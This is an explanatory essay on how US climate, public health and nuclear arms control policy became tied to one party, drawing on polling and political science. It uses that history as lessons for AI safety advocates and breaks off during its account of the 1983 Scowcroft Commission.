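# How advocacy communities recover influence after their policies become tied to one party

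## What it means for a policy to belong to one party, and what counts as recovery

In the United States, some policies have support from both major parties, while others become tied to the Democrats or the Republicans. Climate policy, much of public health and nuclear arms control once had strong support in both parties, but each later spent years as a Democratic cause, at different times and to different degrees. Their advocates then had to regain influence over laws, budgets and official decisions in a country where Republicans regularly win elections. This history is useful to advocates of AI safety, who want rules and research that reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, because a young cause like theirs can also become tied to one party.

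Climate advocates include environmental groups such as the Sierra Club and the Environmental Defense Fund, scientists who speak publicly about warming, and companies that sell clean power. They ask for limits or taxes on greenhouse-gas emissions, subsidies for clean energy, and American membership in international agreements. To pass most laws, they need a majority in the House and 60 of the 100 senators, because a smaller Senate majority cannot force an end to debate. They therefore nearly always need votes from some Republican senators.

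Public health advocates are doctors, epidemiologists (scientists who study how disease spreads), staff of state and local health departments, and professional bodies such as the American Public Health Association. They want vaccination programmes, disease monitoring, research money and, in an emergency, restrictions on ordinary life. Congress sets the budget of the main federal agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but states make most of the rules, so advocates have to persuade governors and state legislatures as well as Congress. They also have to persuade the public, because a vaccination campaign fails if people stay away.

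Nuclear arms controllers are a much smaller community of former diplomats, weapons scientists and a few specialist organisations such as the Arms Control Association. They want treaties that limit nuclear weapons and let each side inspect the other's. A president has to support such a treaty, and then two-thirds of the senators voting have to approve it, so 34 senators can stop one. Few voters follow the subject closely.

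### Party labels and party gaps

A policy has a partisan coding when people take support for it as a sign of belonging to one party. Suppose a guest at a barbecue says that the government should tax fuel more heavily. If the other guests now think they know how this person votes, the tax has a partisan coding. They could not make the same guess about a guest who wants potholes filled.

The party gap is the share of one party that supports a policy minus the share of the other, in percentage points, among either voters or legislators. When Pew surveyed 3,524 adults in March 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans supported more federal climate policy, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). The gap was 56 points, and Pew has not found one below 51 in the ten years it has asked. Other gaps have opened more recently. In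 Gallup's 2026 figures on abortion, reported in Daily Caller News Foundation's *Abortion Became Significantly More Partisan In Past Few Decades, New Poll Shows* (2026), 81% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans call themselves pro-choice, a gap of 64 points. The same series implies gaps of 28 points in 2006 and 16 in 1995.

A policy can be more closely tied to one party than voters' disagreement about it would suggest. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) reported that four in ten Republicans would ban high-capacity ammunition magazines and create a federal database of gun sales, as would most Democrats. Yet 18% of Republicans considered gun violence a major problem, compared with 73% of Democrats. Carnegie also noted that Americans overestimate how far apart voters are, and that the most politically engaged people overestimate it most.

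The gun figures partly reflect salience, or how much attention voters pay to an issue. In a poll of 1,000 registered voters that the Napolitan News Service (2026) published in May, 71% called the economy very important to their vote for Congress and 37% said the same of climate change, which ranked last among the issues listed. Salience can also differ by party. Gallup found in March 2026 that 44% of adults worried a great deal about climate change, close to the record of 46%. Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026) noted that the figure among Republicans was 6%, a new low.

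Issue bundling means tying a cause to positions on unrelated disputes. A residents' group that campaigns for a cycle lane and prints its view of abortion on the same leaflet has bundled the two, and now needs supporters who agree with it about both. Some attempts at bundling fail. Marjory Mecklenburg, who founded one of the earliest anti-abortion groups and was otherwise a liberal Democrat, expected feminists and opponents of the Vietnam War to be the movement's rank and file. But most of the support came from the political right, the political scientist Neil O'Brian told Grossmann (2025) in *How racial realignment ignited the culture war*, and Mecklenburg and the movement eventually parted. Why the feminists stayed away is part of a larger dispute about where voters get their opinions.

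### Do voters follow leaders, or leaders voters?

Most people have little time for politics, so a signal from somebody they trust saves them work. An elite cue is a signal from a party's leaders or trusted figures about what supporters should think of an issue.

The political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope measured the effect in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on abortion, guns, health care, climate change and the minimum wage, so the researchers could truthfully attach his name to either side. They randomly assigned 1,300 Americans to three groups, as BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?* describes. The control group gave its opinions without reading any of Trump's statements. Another group first read about his liberal positions, for example that he favoured a minimum wage above $10 an hour, and the third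 read about his conservative ones. Many people moved towards whichever position they had just seen under his name. Those who moved most knew little about politics, approved of Trump, or called themselves strong Republicans or conservatives, and they moved left as readily as right. Greenberg repeated the experiment in late 2021, after Trump had left office, and the liberal cues still moved Republicans in a liberal direction.

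Party cues have limits, though. Respondents in *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* resisted Trump's off-brand statements on issues that mattered to them personally, but followed his on-brand statements more readily on those issues. Survey experiments may also exaggerate the effect of cues, because they give respondents little more than a name. *The effect of real-news party cues* (Skytte, 2025) tested 70 real news articles about policy proposals, each with and without its party cues, on 12,177 Americans and found mostly modest effects. This may be partly because articles also explain the policy. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) found that information about a policy weakens a party cue, whereas thinking harder without that information does not. Cues are therefore likely to matter most on new or technical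 subjects, where people know little.

Cues from one party's leaders can also push the other party's supporters away from a position. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an analysis of news coverage and concluded that Democratic leaders' statements about climate change had helped to make Republicans more sceptical of the science. The vaccine experiment in *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) is consistent with this. Some respondents received misinformation about a novel vaccine and then a correction from either Democratic or Republican leaders. The correction made people see the vaccine as less harmful only when it came from their own party, and this was equally true of Democrats and Republicans.

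For decades most political scientists have explained the parties' long separation from the top down. In Edward Carmines and James Stimson's 1989 account, party leaders take a new position, activists pick it up and voters follow later. In more recent versions, interest groups lead the change. Abortion provides good evidence for the top-down explanation. In the 1970s, a person's party told you almost nothing about their view of abortion. The national parties took opposite sides in 1980, and their voters came into line roughly a decade later. On this view, anti-abortion campaigners could just as easily have ended up among the Democrats.

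O'Brian (2020), in *Racial Realignment and the Roots of Contemporary Polarization*, sets out that case and then argues that it starts too late. In the earliest opinion polls, O'Brian found that people with conservative views on race were already more likely to hold conservative views on other issues. In a 1940 Gallup poll, 25% of those who opposed a federal law against lynching also opposed compulsory gun registration, compared with 15% of those who supported the law. Neither party had a position on guns until the late 1960s. In a 1965 survey of college students, opponents of affirmative action were 9 points more likely to want abortion restricted, eight years before the Supreme Court established a right to it in *Roe v. Wade*. *Before Reagan* (O'Brian, 2019) showed that by 1972 opponents of abortion were also more likely to vote Republican for president, although the parties had not yet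 diverged on the issue.

To test whether these people had picked up early hints from politicians, O'Brian looked at the quarter of respondents in a 1972 national survey who knew least about the parties. They did not see the Republicans as more conservative on any policy. Racial conservatives in this group were still about 15 points more likely than racial liberals to hold conservative views on abortion. The pattern also held for the environment and defence. In the mid-1970s, 41% of those who thought the civil rights movement was going too fast opposed rules on car emissions, compared with 31% of those who thought it too slow, even though both parties had recently supported environmental reform.

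In O'Brian's account, civil rights turned these private leanings into a party system. In 1964 the national Democrats embraced the civil rights movement, and the Republicans under Barry Goldwater attracted white voters who opposed it. White southern conservatives began to change party and brought their views on guns and abortion with them. Republican politicians could then win votes by moving right on those issues. Ronald Reagan courted these voters in the 1976 primaries, and President Gerald Ford moved right to hold him off. Few issues could have caused such a shift between parties. O'Brian told Grossmann that about 70% of Americans in the early 1960s named civil rights as the country's most important issue, while abortion peaked at 8%, just after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in 2022.

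The early links are real but small. Three-quarters of the people who opposed the anti-lynching law in 1940 did not oppose gun registration, and it took leaders to widen a ten-point difference into today's gaps. O'Brian accepts this. On this account, politicians follow voters while an issue is new, but once the parties have settled their positions, voters mostly follow politicians.

The order matters to anyone who wants to undo a policy's tie to one party. If leaders made the division by themselves, converting a few of them might be enough. If voters' other opinions hold it in place, voters may not follow a leader who crosses over. That is roughly what happened on immigration in the mid-2010s, when leading Republican politicians, donors and media figures tried to move the party in a more liberal direction but its primary voters chose Trump.

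### Four measures of recovery

Recovery means regaining influence over laws, funding or official decisions, whether or not the gap between the parties' voters closes. If the gap had to close, hardly any cause would qualify. Gallup's *Partisan Gaps Expand Most on Government Power, Climate* tracked 24 issues from 2003 to 2023, and on every one the gap either stayed about the same or grew.

The party gap in legislative votes is the simplest measure, and it does sometimes shrink. Jochim (2012), in *The Making of Partisan Issues*, traced party conflict in Congress on 18 issues between 1975 and 2004 and found it surprisingly unstable. Reagan campaigned in 1980 to abolish the federal Department of Education, and Republicans renewed the effort in the mid-1990s. But in 2001 large majorities of both parties passed the No Child Left Behind Act, which greatly expanded the federal role in schools. Final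 votes can make a policy look more bipartisan than it is. O'Brian pointed out to Grossmann that the 1986 immigration law looks bipartisan on its final vote, but the parties were already dividing in the votes on amendments. Persuading individual legislators may also become less effective once a cause is tied to a party. Karol and Thurston, in *From Personal to Partisan*, argue from abortion votes in the California State Assembly that legislators' own backgrounds matter less once parties and interest groups have formed ties.

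A steady gap between the parties can hide a large change in opinion. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose among both Democrats and Republicans over two decades, while the gap between them hardly changed. Agreement among voters also does not guarantee action. After the Program for Public Consultation gave people balanced briefings and the best arguments on each side, majorities in very Republican and very Democratic districts backed the same positions, mostly on bills already before Congress.

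Money and official access include budgets, research grants, seats on advisory committees, jobs in government agencies and meetings with the officials who draft rules. These are often the first things a community loses and the first it gets back. They are easy to overrate, since a committee seat may bring no influence.

The hardest test of recovery is whether a policy survives after the other party takes power, and it can't be applied until then. A programme can remain law and still lose its staff and funds, so survival has to mean that it keeps working. The education truce eventually failed. In March 2025 Trump signed an order to begin closing the Department of Education, which Reagan had wanted to abolish. Climate policy has fared no better in Trump's second term, as his administration quickly reversed measures from the Biden years and before.

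These measures can diverge because different people control them. Voters answer the polls, legislators worry about their next primary, and a few members of the spending committees settle most budget lines. In Jochim's account of party conflict, legislators fear voters when the public is paying attention, and a party with a poor reputation on the issue has reason to compromise. When attention fades, organised groups have more influence, and the parties seldom fight unless groups with opposing interests press them. A community can therefore win back its funds in a part of the budget that gets little attention while public opinion stays just as divided. Congress resumed paying for research on gun violence at the end of 2019, in a decade when Gallup found no narrowing of the party gap on stricter gun laws. A policy can also be lost after winning support from both parties. The Senate approved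 the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, and the United States withdrew from it in 2019.

This comparison covers only three communities, and we can't observe what would have happened if the advocates had done nothing. A pandemic or a war can also change budgets, votes and opinion in the same month, which makes it hard to credit any one strategy. Gallup suspects that the aftermath of the September 2001 attacks explains why the parties barely differed in 2003 on whether government had too much power, and answers to many questions shift with the party of the president. The record is also mostly American. When hostility to immigration grew in Sweden, a separate party, the Sweden Democrats, gained support because of it. In the United States, one of the two big parties has to absorb a new cause or grievance, which probably makes causes more likely to become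 tied to one party there than in many other democracies.

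## How climate and public health policy came to be identified with Democrats

In 1970 the Senate passed amendments to the Clean Air Act, still the basis of American air-pollution law, without a dissenting vote. Congress extended the law in 1990 to deal with acid rain, city smog and the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, and the House passed the bill 401 to 25. Mitch McConnell, later the Republican leader in the Senate, voted for it, and Jim Inhofe, then a Republican congressman from Oklahoma, co-sponsored it. In 2015 Inhofe, by then a senator, carried a snowball into the Senate chamber as evidence against global warming. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber, 2017) recounts both episodes.

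The early agreement was broad but shallow. Guber cites a 1976 study of House votes which found that Democrats already supported environmental measures more than Republicans did, even after allowing for differences between their districts. In 1974, the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Richard Gale warned that business would not willingly accept the costs of regulation, and that enthusiasm from the first Earth Day could only temporarily suppress the usual party differences.

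### From Reagan to the failed bill of 2010

Ronald Reagan wanted less regulation, yet his administration signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, and the Senate approved it unanimously. His officials also helped create the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research. In 1992 George H. W. Bush signed a framework treaty on climate change, which set no binding limits on emissions. The Senate approved it without recording individual votes.

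Voters were not far apart either. The General Social Survey, a national poll, has asked since the 1970s whether the government spends too little on the environment, and in 1990 more than 70% of each party said yes. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* describes a gap between the parties of about 10 points in the late 1970s that closed during the 1980s, while The Society Pages, a sociology website, describes a steady gap from 1974 to 1990. Both describe the gap growing afterwards.

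By then Al Gore, a Democrat, was championing action on climate change in Congress. As a student he had taken classes with Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to study global warming, and in the early 1980s he led House hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. Bill Clinton chose him as his running mate in 1992.

The Clinton administration's first big climate fight came in 1993, over a tax on the heat content of energy, known as the BTU tax. Because it taxed energy rather than carbon, it would have applied to nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit almost no carbon, though wind and solar power were exempt. The administration also granted exemptions to some industries, which weakened the tax and encouraged others to ask for their own. The House passed the tax by 219 votes to 213 as part of Clinton's budget, but senators from oil states objected, including the Democrat David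 Boren of Oklahoma, and the Senate settled for a small rise in the petrol tax. House Democrats had cast an unpopular vote for a tax that never became law. In 1994 the Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years, helped by the energy tax and by the gun lobby's anger at a ban on assault weapons.

Opponents of climate policy were organising during the same years. Fossil-fuel and manufacturing companies had founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, and it spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions. Until about 1996, most conservative think tanks had no public position on climate change, and a single one, the Marshall Institute, produced most of the few sceptical publications. The think tanks' output then rose sharply as governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol. In Congress, the new Republican majority began inviting roughly as many sceptics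 as mainstream climate scientists to testify, although sceptics were a small minority in the field.

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 committed industrialised countries to cutting their emissions and set no limits for developing ones such as China and India. Five months earlier the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty on those terms. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate.

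The administration had campaigned for the treaty that autumn, and political psychologists measured the campaign's effect on public opinion. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, compared national surveys taken just before and just after it. They reported in Resources' *American Opinion on Global Warming* that they interviewed 688 adults before the White House conference on global warming in October and another 725 after the Kyoto talks ended. National opinion hardly changed, with the share who thought the world had been warming going from 77% to 79%.

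Strong partisans, however, had moved apart. The share who thought the world had been warming rose from 72% to 86% among strong Democrats and from 68% to 69% among strong Republicans, widening the party gap from 4 points to 17. The share who expected future warming changed mainly among strong Republicans, falling from 67% to 55%, and that gap grew from 8 points to 21. Nearly all of the change came from people who said they knew little about the subject. Among them, the party gap on past warming grew from 1 point to 20, while among the better informed it grew from 9 to 11. People without a settled view seem to have learned during those months which position their party held.

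Several prominent Republicans still wanted to limit emissions. John McCain sponsored a Senate bill with the Democrat Joe Lieberman in 2003, and Arnold Schwarzenegger signed a state climate law in California in 2006. The same year Gore, who had narrowly lost the 2000 presidential election, released the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*. By 2010 the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming had fallen from 77% to 59%, mainly because Republicans had become more doubtful, according to Pew figures cited in Guber's *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (2013). The film cannot account for the whole decline, since the same years brought a deep recession and the leak of emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, which sceptics presented as proof of manipulated data.

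In 2008 both presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, promised a cap-and-trade system. Under such a system, the government limits total emissions and issues permits up to that limit, and companies that can cut their emissions cheaply sell spare permits to those that cannot. Republicans had good reason to like the idea, since the 1990 Clean Air Act used it against acid rain. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, describe how Obama's victory made supporters of climate action optimistic. In June 2009 a cap-and-trade bill passed the House by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour. Senate leaders gave up on their version in July 2010 without a vote.

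Meanwhile the Tea Party, a populist movement hostile to government spending and regulation, had gained influence in Republican primaries. Bob Inglis, a conservative congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary that summer. He had also disagreed with his voters on other issues, but Republican colleagues could see the risk of supporting climate policy.

### The party gap in opinion

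For almost three decades, Gallup has asked whether the effects of global warming have already begun. In 1998, after the energy tax and Kyoto, Democrats and Republicans gave the same answer. The table compares Gallup's early figures, which Guber reports, with the latest from *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*. It also includes Pew's series on the cause of warming, from Kennedy and Pula's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026).

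| Belief | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of warming have already begun | 1998 | 46% | 47% | −1 | Guber |
| | 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 | Guber |
| | 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 | Gallup |
| Human pollution is the main cause | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 | Gallup |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 | Gallup |
| Warming is mostly due to human activity | 2016 | 66% | 20% | 46 | Kennedy and Pula |
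| | 2026 | 75% | 21% | 54 | Kennedy and Pula |

Pew's figures are lower than Gallup's partly because Pew also lets people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they are unsure.

Between 1998 and 2008, the share of Democrats who thought global warming had begun rose by 30 points, while the Republican share fell by 6. Since 2008 the larger change has been among Republicans, whose share has fallen by 13 points while the Democratic share has risen by 6.

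The gap is also narrower on some questions than on others. According to the Muhlenberg College Institute of Public Opinion's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025), 94% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans saw solid evidence of rising temperatures. Far fewer Republicans accept that people are the main cause. Kennedy and Pula also found that 54% of Republicans want the United States to take part in international climate efforts. Among Republicans under 30, 48% think the federal government does too little about climate change, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

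### Testing the explanations

Jeffrey Heninger, who studied this history for AI Impacts, a research group that mainly studies the future of AI, argues that the split was avoidable. His best evidence is a comparison with other countries. Pew surveyed 17 advanced economies in 2021 and found no significant gap between left and right on climate in seven of them, while the American gap was almost twice as large as any other. France and South Korea have almost no gap on climate despite bitter party conflicts. Heninger infers that particular decisions caused the American split, and he names two in *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*. Environmentalists allied with Gore and the Democrats without also courting rising Republicans, and their allies then lost public fights over two badly designed proposals, the energy tax and Kyoto. He thinks fossil-fuel companies and conservative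 think tanks behaved worse, but he focuses on the environmental movement because other movements can learn from what activists controlled.

If Heninger is right, the partisan gap should open after the alliance with Democrats and the two defeats. The gap on environmental spending did open after 1990, but the alliance is older. Gore was holding his hearings in the early 1980s, and the Sierra Club endorsed a Democrat, Walter Mondale, for president in 1984, yet the gap did not grow in that decade. Gallup also found no gap in 1998, after both defeats, on whether warming had begun.

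The argument also works largely by elimination. Heninger rules out general causes such as ideology and the wider growth of partisanship, and attributes the rest to individual choices. That reasoning is only as good as the list of causes considered. One serious candidate is the conflicting interests of environmentalists and fossil-fuel companies. Both had enough power to win a party's support, and the conflict came to a head in the 1990s because politicians then first proposed measures that would cost the companies a lot of money. If so, somebody would have carried the industry's case into one of the parties whatever the Sierra Club did. The energy tax and Kyoto are also easier to call mistakes in hindsight. Gore lost Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, and if he had won, historians might now call the alliance with him shrewd.

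Stecuła, Cook and colleagues (2025) partly support the conflict-of-interest view in *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation*. They report that climate opinion tends to divide along party lines in countries whose economies rely heavily on fossil fuels, such as the United States, Australia and Brazil, and that the division is weak or absent elsewhere. Heninger took differences between countries as a sign that the outcome depended on individual choices, but this pattern suggests that a country's industries matter too.

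The theory of an industry countermovement goes further, claiming that companies and think tanks manufactured the doubt. Stecuła and colleagues cite an analysis of 91 organisations opposed to climate action, with a combined income of just over $900 million a year in the early 2000s. Many of them also worked on other subjects, so only part of that money went on climate. If the theory is right, public doubt should grow as the sceptics' arguments spread, and the burst of think-tank publications around Kyoto fits. Later years fit less well. The Global Climate Coalition had disbanded by the early 2000s, and mainstream newspapers had largely stopped balancing each climate scientist with a sceptic, yet the gap kept growing. Stecuła and colleagues note that professional sceptics got relatively little space when coverage peaked after Gore's film. But their arguments did reach conservative outlets and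 Republican politicians, and a count of mainstream news stories would miss much of that influence.

The same coverage was full of Democrats, which fits Merkley and Stecula's theory of backlash. They predict that Republican doubt rises when Democratic politicians are prominent in climate news, even when Republican politicians say little. They tracked scepticism quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986, and its changes matched Democratic cues more closely than Republican ones. Until the Tea Party appeared, Republican messages on climate were fewer and more ambiguous. They also ran a survey experiment on 3,000 people to test whether cues could cause the change.

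A backlash should also be strongest among people who follow politics, because they hear more of the other side's cues. In Gallup's 2010 data, Guber found that Democrats and Republicans differed only among people who said they understood the issue. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared doubts about climate change with doubts about evolution. Many conservatives reject both climate science and evolution, but politicians seldom argue about evolution. Following the news was perhaps the best predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it had no effect on their doubts about evolution. If a general distrust of science explained both doubts, following the news should have been related to both in the same way.

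This seems to contradict the 1997 surveys, in which the least informed people changed their views most. The most likely reason is timing. When an issue is new, people without a view learn the parties' positions from a loud campaign, while attentive people already have a view. A decade later, attentive people have absorbed hundreds of cues, and the least interested have forgotten the few they heard.

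But backlash cannot explain the whole partisan gap, because most of the gap that opened between 1998 and 2008 came from Democrats moving towards their own leaders' position. Merkley and Stecula's evidence is mainly about Republican doubt, and much of it is correlation over time in a period when conservative media, the recession and Obama's election were also changing opinion. Their experiment recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose workers are not typical voters.

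Small-government ideology, the remaining explanation, does not seem to be the main cause. Stecuła and colleagues report that free-market beliefs are among the strongest predictors of climate denial. People who dislike regulation also have a motive to doubt a problem that seems to require it. But Republicans held the same beliefs in the 1980s, when they supported environmental treaties. And if ideology were the main cause, carbon taxes and permit markets should appeal to Republicans more than to Democrats, but they appeal to them less.

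I think industry's interests mostly explain why there was a fight, and party cues mostly explain how it reached voters. The choice of Gore as messenger probably affected which party took which side, but the Republicans' closeness to business already made them likely to side with industry. There is little evidence that environmental groups could have prevented the split by themselves.

### The faster route: COVID-19

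Before the pandemic, the parties barely differed on vaccination. In 2019, Pew found that 79% of Republicans thought public schools should require the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, only a few points below the share of Democrats. Many parents who refused vaccines for their children were on the left.

At first the response to COVID-19 also crossed party lines. Ohio, under the Republican governor Mike DeWine, was the first state to announce that it would close all its schools, and in mid-March 2020 President Trump told Americans to avoid gatherings of more than ten people. Trump's message changed within a month. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended face coverings in early April, he announced the advice but said he would not follow it. Two weeks later he called on his supporters to "liberate" Michigan, Minnesota and Virginia, three states with Democratic governors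 and restrictions in force.

In June 2020, more than a thousand health professionals signed an open letter supporting the mass protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, arguing that racism is a threat to health. The letter said this support did not extend to protests against stay-at-home orders. The signatories were weighing relative harms, but a conservative who had missed a funeral that spring because of the restrictions could easily conclude that the rules depended on the protesters' cause.

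The covid-19 vaccine should have been a good test of cue theory, since Trump's administration had paid for much of its development and he wanted the credit. In May 2020, 79% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans told Pew they would take a vaccine, a gap of 14 points. That autumn Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for vice president, said she would take one on doctors' advice but not on Trump's. By then, willingness had fallen by about 20 points in both parties. After Joe Biden's inauguration, it recovered among Democrats but only partly among Republicans, and by February 2021 the gap was 27 points. In September 2021 the health research organisation KFF found that 90% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans had received at least one dose.

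In September 2021, Biden announced that companies with at least 100 employees would have to require Covid vaccination or weekly testing. The Supreme Court blocked the rule in January 2022. Most of the party gap in vaccination had opened before there was any federal mandate for private companies, so the mandates cannot have caused it. They may well have hardened it, and they gave Republican politicians something they could oppose without attacking the vaccine itself.

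Trump could not reverse his voters' scepticism about Covid-19 vaccines. When he recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, part of the crowd booed. Republican leaders had helped create the scepticism, but by then speaking against it was politically risky for them.

The divide then spread beyond COVID-19. Pew found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence that scientists act in the public's interest rose from 14% in April 2020 to 38% in late 2023. Confidence has recovered somewhat since, but in late 2025 about nine in ten Democrats and two in three Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, a gap of roughly 25 points.

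Views of childhood vaccines then became more partisan too, although these vaccines were decades old and had nothing to do with the pandemic. In 2019, 52% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats told Gallup that it was extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children. By 2024 the figures were 26% and 63%. The gap had grown from 15 points to 37, almost entirely because the Republican share fell. Pew found in late 2025 that only about half of Republicans still supported vaccine requirements in state schools, while Democratic support had barely changed.

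Behaviour has changed less than opinion, and most parents in both parties still follow the recommended vaccine schedule. In a 2025 survey of parents by KFF and the Washington Post, 22% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said they had delayed or skipped a recommended vaccine for a child, other than those for flu and COVID-19. In the 2024–25 school year, 92.5% of American kindergartners were vaccinated against measles, down from about 95% before the pandemic and below the level that reliably prevents outbreaks. Government policy has changed more than behaviour. In 2025 Florida's Republican administration announced plans to end all school vaccine requirements. The same year, Trump's health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a former Democrat and longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed every member of the committee that advises the federal government on vaccines.

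No industry stood to lose from vaccination as oil companies did from a carbon tax, and the drug companies sided with the advocates. A policy can evidently become tied to one party without organised business opposition. Hostile cues and rules that affect people's daily lives can be enough.

### What advocates could have controlled

Advocates could not control some of the causes. Environmentalists could not stop oil companies from defending their revenue, and health officials had no control over when the pandemic came or which president was then running for re-election. Gore kept climate research alive in Congress when few others were interested, and it would have been strange to refuse his help because he was a Democrat. Advocates might have looked harder for Republican partners in the early 1990s, before most conservative think tanks had taken a position, although nobody knows how many would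 have agreed. By 2008 they were trying, and Gore's advocacy group paid for a television advertisement in which the Republican Newt Gingrich sat beside Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, and called for action on climate. Three years later, while seeking the Republican presidential nomination, Gingrich called it the dumbest thing he had done in recent years.

Advocates had more control over their own statements. Heninger advises movements to avoid public positions on unrelated disputes. There is weak evidence that taking such positions started the partisan gap on climate, because it is unclear how far environmental groups had taken up other liberal causes when the gap opened. The case is stronger for public health, where the health professionals' letter of June 2020 appeared while people were still forming their views of the restrictions.

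Health officials could also have kept findings apart from instructions. Research can show that a vaccine greatly reduces the risk of dying, but whether an employer should dismiss someone who refuses it is a political question, on which epidemiologists have no special authority. Heninger similarly argues that people who dislike a climate policy become more dismissive of the facts when advocates present the policy and the facts as one. Officials had to give advice in an emergency, so they could not have kept findings and instructions entirely separate, but they could have said more often which was which.

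Environmental advocates were also partly responsible because of the issues they chose. In its early decades the movement worked mostly on local problems, such as smog in Los Angeles and dams in the Grand Canyon, on which people's views were less tied to their party. That is still true of some problems. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 38% of Republicans worried a great deal about polluted drinking water, compared with 6% about climate change (UPI, 2026). A movement that kept its focus on drinking water would have kept more Republican supporters, but it would have done little about global emissions.

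The biggest difference between the two cases was how much time advocates had. For about 16 years between the energy tax and the Tea Party, some leading Republicans were still willing to work with climate advocates. The partisan gap over COVID-19 vaccines nearly doubled in nine months, while health departments were handling an emergency. Any relationships the departments needed with Republican governors, sheriffs and pastors had to exist before March 2020.

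## Nuclear arms control: support lost, regained and lost again, 1979 to 2026

Arms controllers lost much of their Republican support at the end of the 1970s, regained nearly all of it by 1988 and began losing it again in 1999. Climate and public health advocates have not been through this full cycle, so the nuclear case is the best evidence of how a cause can regain support and how long a recovery lasts.

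In 1972 the Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty by 88 votes to 2. Richard Nixon, a Republican, had negotiated the treaty, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each. A companion agreement, SALT I, limited the building of new long-range missiles for five years. In June 1979 Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, signed SALT I's successor, SALT II, which restricted the quality of weapons as well as their number.

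Carter had already cancelled a new bomber and agreed to give Panama control of the Panama Canal. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) describes how such decisions made him look soft on defence to Republicans and to hawks in his own party. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator, compared SALT II to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Carter was still bargaining with wavering senators over the defence budget when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December. He then asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and the Senate never voted on it.

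Ronald Reagan campaigned against SALT II in 1980. Inflation and the American hostages in Iran probably did more to elect him, but after he won 44 states and the Republicans took the Senate for the first time in 26 years, arms control looked like the policy of a defeated Democratic president. Even so, both governments largely kept to the unratified treaty's limits until 1986, years after its supporters had lost the political argument.

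### The freeze campaign

The first organised response came from people who thought treaties like SALT II were too modest. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher in Massachusetts, proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons under an agreement that each side could verify. SALT II took expertise to interpret, but the freeze was simple enough to put to voters as a ballot question. That November it won in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts, and most of the towns there that voted for Reagan also voted for the freeze.

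The organisers tried to keep the nuclear freeze from looking left-wing. They put their national office in St Louis, away from the older peace groups on the coasts, and asked churches, town meetings and city councils for support. In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York, and that autumn freeze measures passed in nine of the ten states that voted on one. Polls usually found about 70% of Americans in favour, though support fell steeply when pollsters described a freeze that the Soviets might break.

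The politicians were more divided. Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982. The House rejected a version by two votes that August, then passed one in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. Among those voting, 84% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans supported it. The resolution was not binding, and the Republican Senate shelved its own version that October by 58 votes to 40.

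Reagan gave the opposing cue. In 1982 he said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the freeze movement's sincere supporters, and in March 1983 he told a convention of evangelical Christians that a freeze would be "a very dangerous fraud". Nearly every candidate for the 1984 Democratic presidential nomination endorsed the freeze, and the party put it in its platform. The nominee, Walter Mondale, lost 49 states. If about 70% of the public wanted a freeze and 59% of voters chose Reagan, many people must have backed both. The freeze became a Democratic cause in Congress and in presidential campaigns while many Republican voters still supported it, as the top-down account of party division would predict.

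### The Scowcroft Commission

A small group of House Democrats gained influence by a different route. In December 1982 the House refused to pay for production of the MX, a large missile with ten warheads, because nobody could agree on where to put it so that it would survive a Soviet attack. In January 1983 Reagan asked a commission to find an answer. Its chairman, Brent Scowcroft, had been Gerald Ford's national security adviser, and several of its members and advisers had served under Carter, including his defence secretary, Harold Brown.

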